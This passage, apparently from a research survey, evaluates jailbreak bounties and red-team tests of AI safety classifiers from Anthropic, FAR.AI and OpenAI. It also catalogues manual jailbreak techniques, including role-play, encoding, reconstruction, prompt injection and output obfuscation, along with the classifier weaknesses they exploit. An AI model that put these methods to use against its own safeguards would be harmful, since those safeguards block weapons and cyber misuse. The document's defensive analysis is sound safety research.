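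These differences can decide the outcome. Imagine a jailbreak that has an 80% chance of getting a passing answer to any question, independently of the others:

| Requirement | Chance that this jailbreak meets it |
|---|---|
| At least 54 of 72 requests | 88% |
| At least six of eight questions | 80% |
| All five questions | 33% |
| All eight questions | 17% |
| All ten questions | 11% |

This jailbreak would probably count as universal for FAR.AI and as a high-risk vulnerability for Anthropic, but it would probably fail both of OpenAI's challenges. It would certainly fail them if the attacker had to adapt the prompt to each question. The table also shows that a requirement to answer every question is easier to meet on a shorter test, although OpenAI may have compensated by choosing harder questions.

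The opposite can also happen, because FAR.AI requires more of each answer. Three automated evaluators, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, score each answer from 0 to 1, one for compliance with the harmful request, one for relevance to the attacker's goal, and one for coverage of the rubric. An answer needs at least 0.75 for compliance and relevance and 0.5 for coverage. If FAR.AI used the bread rubric, an answer would have to cover 6 of the 12 topics, compared with 4 in Anthropic's bounty. A jailbreak that earned 5 points on every question would therefore be universal in Anthropic's bounty but fail on every question under FAR.AI's criteria.

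### Harmless answers that scored well

An answer graded with a rubric earns credit for mentioning the right things, and participants in the first bounty learned to exploit this. Sharma and colleagues identify two main strategies among the most serious reports. Some participants reworded the question until it was nearly harmless. In the bread example, someone might ask about baked goods in general and get an answer that covers flour, water and oven temperatures but isn't enough to make a sourdough loaf. Others asked for very long answers, which touched on so many subjects that some matched the rubric.

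The researchers print one answer that describes an ordinary industrial process. It scored 8 of 12 points on a weapons question, while an answer from a helpful-only model scored 10, but after reading both, the researchers judged the first much less useful to an attacker. The grader had instructions to mark a topic as present even when the answer as a whole made little sense. In the paper's automated tests, but not in the bounty, another language model then checked whether the answer addressed the original question. The researchers found that separating this check from the point-counting reduced this kind of grading error.

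Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants mostly exploited the grading rather than defeating the classifiers. This conclusion favors the company that built the classifiers, but it has some support, since the bounty's prompts succeeded 16% of the time on a model without safety training. However, that sample included failed attempts, and the successful prompts may have kept more of their dangerous content than the rest.

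Other evaluators try to avoid this problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automated evaluators with human judgements. One of them, JailMeter, first extracts the parts of an answer relevant to the original question and then judges whether those parts are complete enough, so padding should help an attacker less. The study reports "agreement" with the human labels rather than "correctness" because people also make labeling mistakes.

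### Successes that the grader missed

FAR.AI checked its three evaluators against 600 answers that members of its red team had labeled by hand. The evaluators agreed with 89.0% of the labels. They wrongly counted 2.3% of the answers labeled as failures as jailbreaks, but missed 23.6% of the labeled jailbreaks overall and about a third of those in biology. The labelers were not experts in weapons or biology, so although they could judge whether an answer was specific, they could not reliably judge whether it was correct.

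The missed successes make FAR.AI's definition stricter than it looks. If the error rates were the same for every jailbreak, one that truly worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% (0.9 × 76.4% + 0.1 × 2.3%), below the 75% needed to count as universal. To reach a measured 75%, it would have to work on about 98% of requests. FAR.AI still found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two models, so the error rates probably differ between jailbreaks, with some producing answers that are easier to recognise. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted the jailbreaks their tests produced.

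Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 used Claude as the grader, and Claude sometimes refused to grade harmful material. This happened with about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Most of the affected participants ran the grader again. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth. The refusals are unlikely to have changed who won, but a contest without retries or a later review could have missed a successful jailbreak.

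### The 128-token fault

The grader can also correctly score an answer that the user should never have received. This happened in Anthropic's first bounty, where the leak let through up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the output classifier flagged the answer. Even a short passage can add several points to the score because rubrics give points for individual facts.

If nobody had traced this fault, the paper would have reported one universal jailbreak instead of none. Cunningham and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs also created effective jailbreaks during their later work, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end.

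### How a test differs from a real attack

Contest participants get help that a real attacker would not. They know exactly which questions to ask, and in the first bounty Anthropic also described the system's architecture to them. Most importantly, they get feedback on their answers. For most of the first bounty, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more. During the February 2025 demonstration, they could use the grader as they went along. An attacker without expert knowledge would have to test the instructions by following them, which takes far longer and may be dangerous.

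Participants in the demonstration also faced fixed classifiers. Anthropic says that on a live product it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers. This protection depends on Anthropic noticing the attack in time, and it may work less well against someone who has few attempts blocked while developing a method.

Other conditions limit participants. The demonstration lasted a week, and nobody passed all eight questions until the sixth day, so a longer contest might well have produced more successes. A determined group can keep working for months. Participants in the bounties also had to work on preset questions in a chat, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks on models that use tools or carry out long tasks on their own.

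The first bounty paid at most $15,000 for a report, and an answer earned its full share once it reached half the baseline's score. After that, participants had no financial reason to look for the missing details, even if their method could have supplied them. Anthropic later raised the maximum to $35,000 and added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached 75% of the baseline. The bonus gives participants some reason to continue, though a much weaker one than an attacker who needs working instructions would have.

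## The kinds of manual jailbreak and the weakness each one tests

A harmful request has to get past the assistant's trained refusal, the classifiers and the software that connects them. Different kinds of jailbreak test different parts of this system, so a successful one shows the developer which part needs work. Most of the public evidence about manual techniques comes from Anthropic. Besides its papers and its summary of the February 2025 demonstration, the company published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which describes what government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found.

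These accounts list techniques that worked but don't give a success rate for each, and a single jailbreak often uses several. A listed technique therefore contributed to at least one successful jailbreak, but may not have been enough by itself.

### Techniques aimed at the model's judgement

In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the assistant to answer as a character, or within a story, where its usual rules supposedly don't apply. This mainly tests trained refusal. Role-play should have less influence on a classifier, because the classifier isn't asked to play the part and dangerous instructions are just as dangerous when a character gives them. But Anthropic lists role-play among the most successful strategies in the February 2025 demonstration. Participants often set it up through the system prompt, which contains standing instructions normally written by a developer, and which models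 give more weight to than a user's messages. Anthropic varies the system prompts in its training examples, which should help the classifier judge content regardless of the setting. Timm and colleagues recommend training the assistant never to let a user's instructions redefine its role or switch off its safety rules. They also note that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning levels, since more deliberation gives them more chance to detect a suspicious framing.

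Gradual escalation starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden subject over many turns, so that no message seems much worse than the last. The assistant may treat each step as a continuation of what it has already agreed to discuss, and a filter that checks each message separately may not block any of them. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty tried this, but Sharma and colleagues don't name it among the main strategies behind the most serious reports. The synthetic attacks they used for training included multi-turn conversations, and Timm and colleagues advise developers to give filters the conversation history. It's less clear how well current models resist a patient person, because FAR.AI's tests used only fixed follow-up messages, whereas a person can adapt each message to the previous answer.

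Prompt injection hides instructions or false information in material that the system should treat only as content. It can affect the classifier as well as the assistant, because both are language models that read the attacker's text. Government testers found that certain false annotations could get a conversation past some of Anthropic's early classifiers entirely, apparently because the classifiers treated the attacker's claims about the text as evidence about it. Anthropic says it has patched these weaknesses.

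Templates are ready-made prompts into which a user inserts a request. They save effort, but developers can collect them as easily as attackers can. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. They therefore usually kept the technique and changed the wording. Because a technique can be reworded this way, blocking a known prompt is only a partial fix. The researchers recommend that developers turn each jailbreak they discover into a reusable template and include it in later tests, to check whether the defense covers the technique or only one wording of it.

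### Techniques that disguise the request

Innocent rewording removes the signs of bad intent from a question while keeping as much of its content as possible. It tests the classifier's boundary between permitted and forbidden subjects, and it works if the classifier relies on dangerous questions sounding dangerous. It was one of the two main strategies in the most serious reports from the first bounty, although the reworded questions often produced much less dangerous answers. Training on paraphrases helps a classifier recognise the same request in different words, and the output classifier provides a second check if a mild question produces a dangerous answer.

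Testers have responded to rewording by choosing their questions more carefully. Two outside experts rated whether half of FAR.AI's 360 test requests could be made to sound harmless without changing their substance, and the team revised those that could. The experts disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial and educational ones. Developers will probably struggle most with rewording in those subjects, because even specialists can't always tell what a question is for.

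Word substitution replaces revealing terms with innocent ones, while encoding rewrites the text in another form, such as a cipher. Both test whether the classifier can read everything the assistant can. A classifier will miss the request if it relies on familiar vocabulary or cannot decode the text. Both techniques were among the most successful in the February 2025 demonstration, and government testers also used them against Anthropic's classifiers.

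The main defense is to augment the training examples. To test whether this also works against unfamiliar disguises, Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 synthetic attacks that used techniques and transformations absent from the training. The guarded system refused over 95% of them, and no single transformation got answers to all ten questions, so the training clearly generalises to some new disguises. But software assembled those attacks in advance, while a person can keep looking for the disguise that a particular classifier handles worst. After the government tests, Anthropic wrote that its improved detection could block disguised content "regardless of encoding method", a stronger claim than any finite set of tests could support.

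Putting text in an image tests whether the classifier receives the same material as the assistant. If the assistant can read images but the classifier examines only typed text, the classifier may miss the most important part of the prompt. Participants tried this in the first bounty, though Sharma and colleagues don't name it among the main successful strategies. Timm and colleagues recommend filters that also read text extracted from images. A probe on the assistant's activations could help in principle, because it uses the assistant's own processing of the image and doesn't need a separate program to extract the text.

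A reconstruction attack scatters parts of a harmful request through a larger, harmless text and relies on the assistant to put them together. The input classifier receives all the parts but may not combine them, so it fails if it can detect only harmful requests that appear in one readable piece. Government testers built universal jailbreaks that fragmented harmful text in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues identify reconstruction as one of two classes of attack that evaded the first-generation design, and Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier.

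The red-teaming results support that change, but less strongly than the headline comparison suggests. Red-teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier over 226,000 queries. At the old design's rate, they would have found about four on average, with roughly a 21% chance of finding two or fewer. The two-stage cascade also judges prompts and answers together, and including it strengthens the evidence. Red-teamers found seven high-risk vulnerabilities in the two newer systems over 795,000 queries, compared with about 15 expected at the old rate. However, these totals combine all techniques, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from stopping reconstruction attacks.

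An attacker can also break a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and ask about them separately. Unlike in a reconstruction attack, the attacker puts the results together, so the complete request may never appear in any conversation. This tests a weakness of every classifier that judges one exchange at a time, including an exchange classifier. Participants in the first bounty tried to break tasks up, but Sharma and colleagues don't list this among the main successful strategies either. One reason may be that Anthropic's constitution forbids many steps of a weapons process as subjects in their own right, so a piece has to be quite general to look harmless. The attacker then has to know which general questions to ask and how the answers fit together. The most relevant defense is offline monitoring, which can look for patterns of misuse across conversations afterward.

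### Disguised answers

In output obfuscation, the attacker gets the assistant to disguise its answer, which tests the output classifier. Cunningham and colleagues identify this as the other class of attack that evaded the first-generation design. Red-teamers used substitutions, metaphors and riddles whose meaning depended on what the user had written earlier.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that many disguised answers, including those in standard encodings, can be decoded without the prompt. Catching these takes a more capable or better-trained output classifier, and adding the prompt may make little difference. When the meaning does depend on the prompt, the classifier has to see the prompt too, as an exchange classifier does, because better training on answers can't supply that context. Government testers also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a way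 Anthropic's standard detection missed. Anthropic says it responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of patching that one attack. It doesn't name the new design in that account, but the description fits the exchange classifier.

To catch disguised answers, Timm and colleagues also recommend monitoring the assistant's reasoning before it replies. The assistant may work out the harmful content in plain language before disguising it. The reasoning also doesn't have to follow the user's instructions about style, so an attacker may have less control over its form. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training assistants to resist requests for obfuscation. Disguises usually make answers less accurate, but the loss of accuracy varies widely, so developers can't rely on it to make a reply useless.

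### Dual-use requests presented as legitimate work

Some requests need no disguise because many people make them for good reasons. A security professional may have to break into a system to show its owner that it is vulnerable, and a criminal may ask for the same help. According to Anthropic's July 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards, the two cases differ in who is doing the work and with whose authorisation. A classifier usually can't verify either from the conversation. Presenting a harmful request as legitimate work therefore tests the policy the classifier enforces as much as its ability to detect attacks.

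Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses offer attackers far more than defenders, or could do very great harm. Building ransomware is an example.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing software exploits, are part of professional security work but closely resemble real attacks.
- Low-risk dual uses tend towards defense and include finding vulnerabilities that other available models can already find.
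- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing security updates, have little potential for abuse.

Fable 5's classifiers aim to block everything in the first two categories, even though that includes work security professionals do every day. Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking high-risk dual uses until it can better limit access to known legitimate users. The classifiers also block a large share of low-risk requests as a safety margin, but the boundary between blocked and allowed requests still falls among requests that look much alike.

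The boundary for vulnerability-finding requests also changes over time. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, while allowing it to find easier ones. Whether a request is permitted therefore depends partly on what competing models can do, which changes with each new release and which a classifier can't infer from the request's text. The June 2026 bypass of Fable 5 involved requests of this ambiguous kind, and Anthropic responded with a new classifier that also flags harmless coding work more often.

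### Faults in the surrounding software

A classifier's correct decision protects no one if the surrounding software doesn't act on it, as happened with the 128-token leak in Anthropic's first bounty. Content may also never reach the classifier. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes configuration faults that let malicious content enter or leave OpenAI's products without triggering moderation. UK AISI found them while testing the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer.

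Fixing these faults is different from fixing a classifier that has misjudged a prompt. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports to OpenAI. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to train the classifiers further. More training would not have helped with content that bypassed the classifiers completely. OpenAI found end-to-end tests of the product especially useful, which matches Anthropic's experience.

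A software fault may also look harmless until someone combines it with a weakness in the model, so testing the software and the model separately can miss the attack. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought nobody could exploit them because of other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where that user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The victim would have been the product's user, so this was not a jailbreak for obtaining weapons information.

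### Why the best-known jailbreaks were missing

Participants in Anthropic's first bounty knew about the famous jailbreaks and tried some of them, including templates such as DAN. But the successful reports included neither many-shot prompting nor "God-Mode", a published jailbreak that works on models without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues don't name DAN among the main successful strategies either.

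God-Mode and many-shot prompting both leave the harmful intent explicit, so the request and the answer remain visible to the classifiers. Many-shot prompting may even make detection easier, because it fills the prompt with examples of harmful conversations.

Well-known jailbreaks were probably also at a disadvantage because Anthropic's synthetic training attacks drew on known techniques. Participants also had little reason to persist with one that the classifiers kept blocking, since they could pass the grading more easily by rewording their requests to sound innocent.

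This is good evidence that old jailbreaks don't automatically transfer to a guarded model. It is weaker evidence about commercial products, because a classifier as strict as the prototype should stop almost anything openly harmful. Persona prompts can still be useful against classifiers, since role-play was among the successful strategies in February 2025. It may have worked because participants combined it with something that hid the request or the answer, which DAN alone doesn't do.

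### Why attackers combine techniques

An attacker who faces both trained refusal and classifiers usually needs one technique to get the model to comply and another to hide the request from the classifiers. A model can therefore resist each technique separately but fail when an attacker combines them.

Timm and colleagues built their tests around this problem, using 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add context or pressure, 17 change the form of the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. Even with restrictions on which blocks could go together, they could form more than 100 million possible prompts.

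Adding more techniques doesn't always make a jailbreak stronger. The red-teamer who wrote FAR.AI's expert attacks relied on a few techniques that tended to help, while the random combinations also included techniques that made no difference or lowered the success rate. Timm and colleagues allowed at most one change of form in each prompt, because models tend not to understand prompts with several and so can't give the attacker useful help.

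On the two models that failed, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert combinations also worked more often than random ones in several domains. Both kinds did best in largely the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairs of model and domain, so expertise in these tests mostly made existing weaknesses easier to exploit rather than uncovering different ones.

Timm and colleagues recommend that every developer test combined attacks as well as individual ones. Their expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. The developer had apparently made biology safer without solving the general problem of combined techniques. The defensive changes in the table may also work better in some domains than in others.

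| Class | Layer it tests | Assumption it exposes | Reported success | Defensive change or recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and personas | Mainly trained refusal | A fictional setting won't affect the judgement | Yes, in February 2025 | Varied system prompts in training; safety rules that users can't override |
| Gradual escalation | Trained refusal and input classifier | Each message can be judged separately | Tried in the first bounty, not named as a main success | Multi-turn training attacks; filters that use conversation history |
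| Innocent rewording | Boundary between permitted and forbidden subjects | Dangerous questions sound dangerous | Passed the grading, often with less harmful answers | Paraphrased training examples; better test questions |
| Word substitution and encoding | Input and output classifiers | The classifier can read whatever the assistant can | Yes, in February 2025 and government tests | Translated and transformed training examples |
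| Text in images | Input classifier | The classifier receives everything the assistant does | Tried in the first bounty, not named as a main success | Filters that read text in images |
| Splitting a request (reconstruction) | Input classifier | A harmful request appears in one readable piece | Yes, against the first-generation design | Exchange classifier |
| Breaking a task into harmless-looking pieces | Any classifier that judges single exchanges | The harm is visible within one exchange | Tried in the first bounty, not named as a main success | Offline monitoring for patterns of misuse |
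| Prompt injection and templates | Trained refusal and the classifier itself | Text under review can't influence the reviewer | Yes for prompt injection; exact copies of public templates tend to fade | Patches; tests with reworded versions |
| Disguised answers (output obfuscation) | Output classifier | An answer can be understood without its prompt | Yes, against the first-generation design | Exchange classifier; monitoring of reasoning |
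| Dual-use requests | Policy and classifier threshold | The text reveals purpose and authorisation | Yes, in June 2026, though Anthropic considers it minor | New classifier; access controls |
| Faults in surrounding software | Software and configuration | All content reaches the classifier, and its decisions take effect | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI | Software repairs; end-to-end testing |

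## Results of Anthropic's public contests and bug bounties

Many of the techniques in the table became known because Anthropic invited outsiders to attack its classifiers, usually offering payment. The company has published results from six of these campaigns: a bounty announced in 2024, a public demonstration in February 2025, and four later campaigns reported together in January 2026. In each, Anthropic built the target, set the questions and graded the answers.

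### The first bounty

In August 2024, Anthropic opened applications for an expanded bug bounty program, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safety system it had not yet released (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). The announcement mentioned CBRN weapons and cybersecurity, but all ten questions that participants received were about CBRN weapons.

About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. Over two months, they tried to get answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet while the prototype classifiers protected it. The payment for a report depended on how many of the ten questions it answered, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

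The participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained a universal jailbreak as Anthropic had defined it. How impressive this is depends on how many questions an attack has to answer and in how much detail:

| Standard | Reports that met it |
|---|---|
| All ten questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model | 0 |
| More than six questions, with at least half the detail | 9 |
| More than five questions, with the same detail as an unguarded model | 0 |

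According to the paper's abstract, nobody extracted information at a similar level of detail to an unguarded model "across most target queries". This is true only because the claim requires similar detail. Nine reports answered most of the questions at half the detail.

Those nine reports also come close to Anthropic's later definition of a high-risk vulnerability, which requires six answers out of eight, or 75%. A report with seven answers out of ten scores 70%. If Anthropic had counted this way in 2024, it might have announced several serious vulnerabilities instead of announcing that no one had found a universal jailbreak. Heavy rewording made many of these answers less dangerous than their scores suggest, but the same could be true of some vulnerabilities in the later campaigns.

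The bounty shows that a very strict classifier can stop a large group of motivated people from getting everything they ask for. It provides little evidence of how well a commercial product would resist jailbreaks, because this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

### The February 2025 demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants worked through eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no money at first, but on the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

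The demonstration drew 13,960 people, who started more than 800,000 chats and spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more on it. Anthropic emphasises the smaller figures for the 339 people who passed at least one question, who accounted for more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours. Those figures leave out people who were merely curious, but also anyone who worked hard and never passed the first question. The four winners were about 1.2% of the 339 and 0.03% of all participants. Neither percentage is a good estimate of a determined attacker's chances, since most people in both groups had other commitments that week.

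For five days nobody passed all eight levels. By the end six people had passed the seventh level, and four entrants, one of them a team of two, had passed the eighth:

- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, the team, were the first to pass every level with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered universal.
- Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass every level by any means.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp passed with the jailbreak that Anthropic called borderline. Besides supplying parts of the last answer, it needed substantial changes for some of the other questions.
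- Andres Aldana also passed every level.

The two advertised prizes came to $30,000, but Anthropic chose to pay the other two winners as well, which brought the total to $55,000. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, two entrants used several separate jailbreaks rather than a universal or borderline-universal one.

The difference between one jailbreak and several would hardly matter to someone who needed only those eight answers. It matters more when the questions change, because a universal jailbreak should also work on a ninth question, while jailbreaks that each fit one question require a new one every time. The inventor of a universal jailbreak can also pass it on to someone less skilled. Anthropic was right to treat the two as different, but "one universal jailbreak" is a narrow description of the week's results, since four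 entrants got answers to all eight questions.

The results of the demonstration and the first bounty are compatible even if both systems were equally robust. If skilled participants found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, as they did in the demonstration, they would find 1.3 on average in the first bounty's estimated 4,720 hours, with about a 28% chance of finding none. There are still good reasons to think that the demonstration was easier to beat. Participants could use an automatic grader as they went along, and its classifiers were probably less strict. Anthropic doesn't say exactly which version it put online, but the improved classifiers in its paper, which refused far less ordinary traffic, also covered only chemical weapons.

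Anthropic would have found it harder to keep quiet about a bad result in the demonstration than in any of the bounties described here. It had promised beforehand to announce any successful jailbreaks, and thousands of people knew the contest was taking place.

### Four more campaigns

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced another bounty, for an updated version of its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It invited participants from the first bounty, took applications from new ones and offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. By 22 May this programme had ended, and Anthropic moved the participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4.

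These announcements fit the campaigns that Cunningham and colleagues reported in January 2026, although their paper gives no dates for most of the red teaming. Each campaign used eight CBRN questions, and the maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. For the last two systems, Anthropic gave participants free access to the guarded model instead of credits, partly because credits could be spent on other things.

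| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None at close to full detail |
| Production-grade system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

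The cascade's result may not be comparable with those of the other systems. For the others, Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if all eight answers had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. For the cascade, they say only that no single jailbreak answered every question at a "similar" level of detail. This may be loose wording, but it leaves open whether some attack answered all eight questions with at least half the detail.

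Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks against the cascade. Bounty participants had sent it 569,000 queries, more than twice as many as they sent to the exchange classifier, and their results alone would have suggested that the cascade was the safer of the two against universal jailbreaks. A bounty shows what its own participants can find under its rules. The experts evidently had an advantage, perhaps skill, time or better tools, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

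The guarded model also changed from one campaign to the next. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affects the comparison much, because the earlier paper found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. But an attack also needs the guarded model to carry out the attacker's instructions. A more capable model may understand a disguised request that confused its predecessor, or it may be better at refusing. Because the classifiers changed too, these effects can't be isolated from the campaign results.

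### Which systems were in live use

The prototype in the first bounty and the February 2025 demonstration were not live products. According to Anthropic, the classifiers in the May 2025 bounty had also not been publicly deployed when the bounty began.

The 2026 paper is less clear about how its four systems were deployed. An appendix describes all four as having gone through "both deployment and human red-teaming", and a caption says that the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment to production traffic. For the production-grade system, however, the main text specifies a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system's decisions did not take effect. Anthropic's public summary shortens this to "one month of deployment", which most readers would take to mean that the system was blocking real users. The appendix may be using "deployment" just as loosely for the other three.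 The safest conclusion is that Anthropic ran all four on real traffic and that the production-grade system's published refusal rate comes from shadow deployment.

The red-teamers had their own access to each guarded model, separate from that traffic. Their results are good evidence of how the classifiers respond to attacks, but they don't show whether Anthropic would have noticed and banned the attackers.

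### Why the summary counts one universal jailbreak

In its summary of the new research, Anthropic says it ran a bug bounty on its first-generation classifiers "in which one universal jailbreak was found". Neither paper gives that number. Sharma and colleagues report no universal jailbreaks in the first bounty, and Cunningham and colleagues report four against the same kind of system.

The summary probably refers to the February 2025 demonstration, which also ran through HackerOne, paid cash prizes and produced one jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal. The only candidate from the first bounty was a report that exploited the 128-token software fault, and Anthropic had already decided not to count that report against the classifiers.

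The four jailbreaks in the paper come from a later campaign, in which Anthropic tested its own rebuilt version of the first-generation design on a newer Claude model. The summary may therefore be right about the contest it describes. But it omits the later, worse result for the same design, so someone who read only the summary would think the old classifiers had one known universal jailbreak, when they had at least five, plus the borderline case.

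The five universal jailbreaks against the old design were rare, at roughly one for every 200,000 attempts. One came from about 300,000 interactions in the demonstration, and four came from 695,000 queries in the later campaign. The combined rate is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two contests used different questions and different rules for whose attempts to count. Still, their separate rates are close enough to suggest that the demonstration's one success wasn't a fluke, and that a sustained campaign of a few hundred thousand attempts should be expected to break a system of this kind.

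### How strong the evidence of improvement is

Cunningham and colleagues say the production-grade system was the most robust of the four. It had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on one discovery, and a system no better than the first-generation one would have had about a 12% chance of doing as well.

That figure comes from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing a certain number of rare, independent events when their average number is known. At the first-generation system's rate, the average number of high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries would be

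*λ* = 13 × 198,000 / 695,000 ≈ 3.7

and the chance of finding none or one would be

*P*(0 or 1) = *e*^(−*λ*) × (1 + *λ*) ≈ 0.025 × 4.7 ≈ 0.12

The same calculation for all three newer systems gives:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities expected at the old rate | Found | Chance of finding so few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exchange classifier | 4.2 | 2 | 21% |
| Two-stage cascade | 10.6 | 5 | 5% |
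| Production-grade system | 3.7 | 1 | 12% |

The cascade has the best evidence of improvement in this table because it was tested most. Its discovery rate was higher than the production-grade system's, but half of ten is harder to attribute to chance than one of four.

These percentages are also calculated as if the old rate were exact, although it comes from only 13 discoveries. Allowing for chance variation in both rates raises the figure for the production-grade system from 12% to about 15%. With one discovery in 198,000 queries, the 95% confidence interval for that system's true rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the old system's measured rate of 0.0187.

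The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the production-grade system is even weaker evidence of improvement. Red-teamers found four in the old system in 695,000 queries, which is an average of 1.1 per 198,000 queries, the size of this campaign. If the new system were no better, there would still be about a 32% chance of finding none. That chance would fall below 5% only after about 520,000 queries. The exchange classifier's results are also weak evidence of a drop in universal jailbreaks. Red-teamers found one in 226,000 queries, close to the 1.3 expected at the old rate, even though the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was less than half the old one.

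The case for the three newer systems is stronger when their results are combined. All three evaluate the prompt and the answer together, which was the main design change. The first-generation system received 41% of the queries in the four campaigns but accounted for 13 of the 21 high-risk vulnerabilities (62%). If all four systems had been equally robust, a split at least this unfavourable to the first-generation system would have occurred about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer systems are harder to break.

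Within that family, the counts don't show that the final system is better than the cascade. At the cascade's rate, red-teamers would have found an average of 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would have found none or one almost half the time. Outside experts did break the cascade, and the paper doesn't report whether they also attacked the production-grade system, so it would be rash to conclude from the bounty alone that they would have failed against it.

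Someone who discovers a weakness may also turn it into several successful attacks, so vulnerabilities can come in clusters. Chance then produces larger differences between campaigns than the Poisson distribution allows for. Anthropic has another reason to prefer the final design, which is that combining a probe with an external classifier also worked best on a stored collection of human attacks. But attackers in a stored collection can't adapt to the system being tested, which is the reason for running a live campaign. The final system costs far less to run than the others and may well be at least as robust as the cascade. The published counts support that claim more firmly than they support a ranking.

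### Later programmes without published results

Anthropic has since made its bounty permanent. According to the March 2026 version of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants can report jailbreaks at any time and receive up to $35,000 for each new universal one. The questions are now about biology. Participants get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its live classifiers, so the program tests deployed protections, unlike the early campaigns. Anthropic also wants to learn whether its monitoring systems detect the attacks.

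The programme's rules make it unlikely that outsiders will learn much from it. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may reveal only that the programme exists and that they take part. They can't describe the classifiers or the questions, and they can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed the weakness. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but the rules also cover the number of universal jailbreaks reported, which would reveal far less. Participants may therefore have succeeded without any public announcement.

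Anthropic lists the bounty among the defenses around its deployed classifiers, along with more powerful offline classifiers and outside firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. The bounty can be useful as a defense without producing any public evidence, because Anthropic gets a chance to fix every weakness that someone sells to it.

In July 2026, shortly after Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic opened a separate programme for security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of that model through HackerOne. The announcement mentions no reward, test questions or results. The company proposed to rate the severity of each jailbreak from 0 to 4 instead of counting answers. The rating adds up scores for how much the technique adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily an attacker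 could learn of it. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of its other scores. These ratings would be hard to compare with the results of the CBRN bounties, but they would distinguish trivial bypasses from dangerous ones better than a count of passed questions does.

OpenAI has run similar bounties for biology. The first, for ChatGPT Agent, had ten questions and offered $25,000 for a single universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten with several jailbreaks. In September 2025, OpenAI repeated the challenge with GPT-5 for the same rewards, according to its announcement, and put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. The GPT-5.5 bounty of April 2026 covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application.

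In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this last bounty into a permanent private programme, added GPT-5.6 and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. None of these announcements reports how many people took part, how many attempts they made or whether anyone won.

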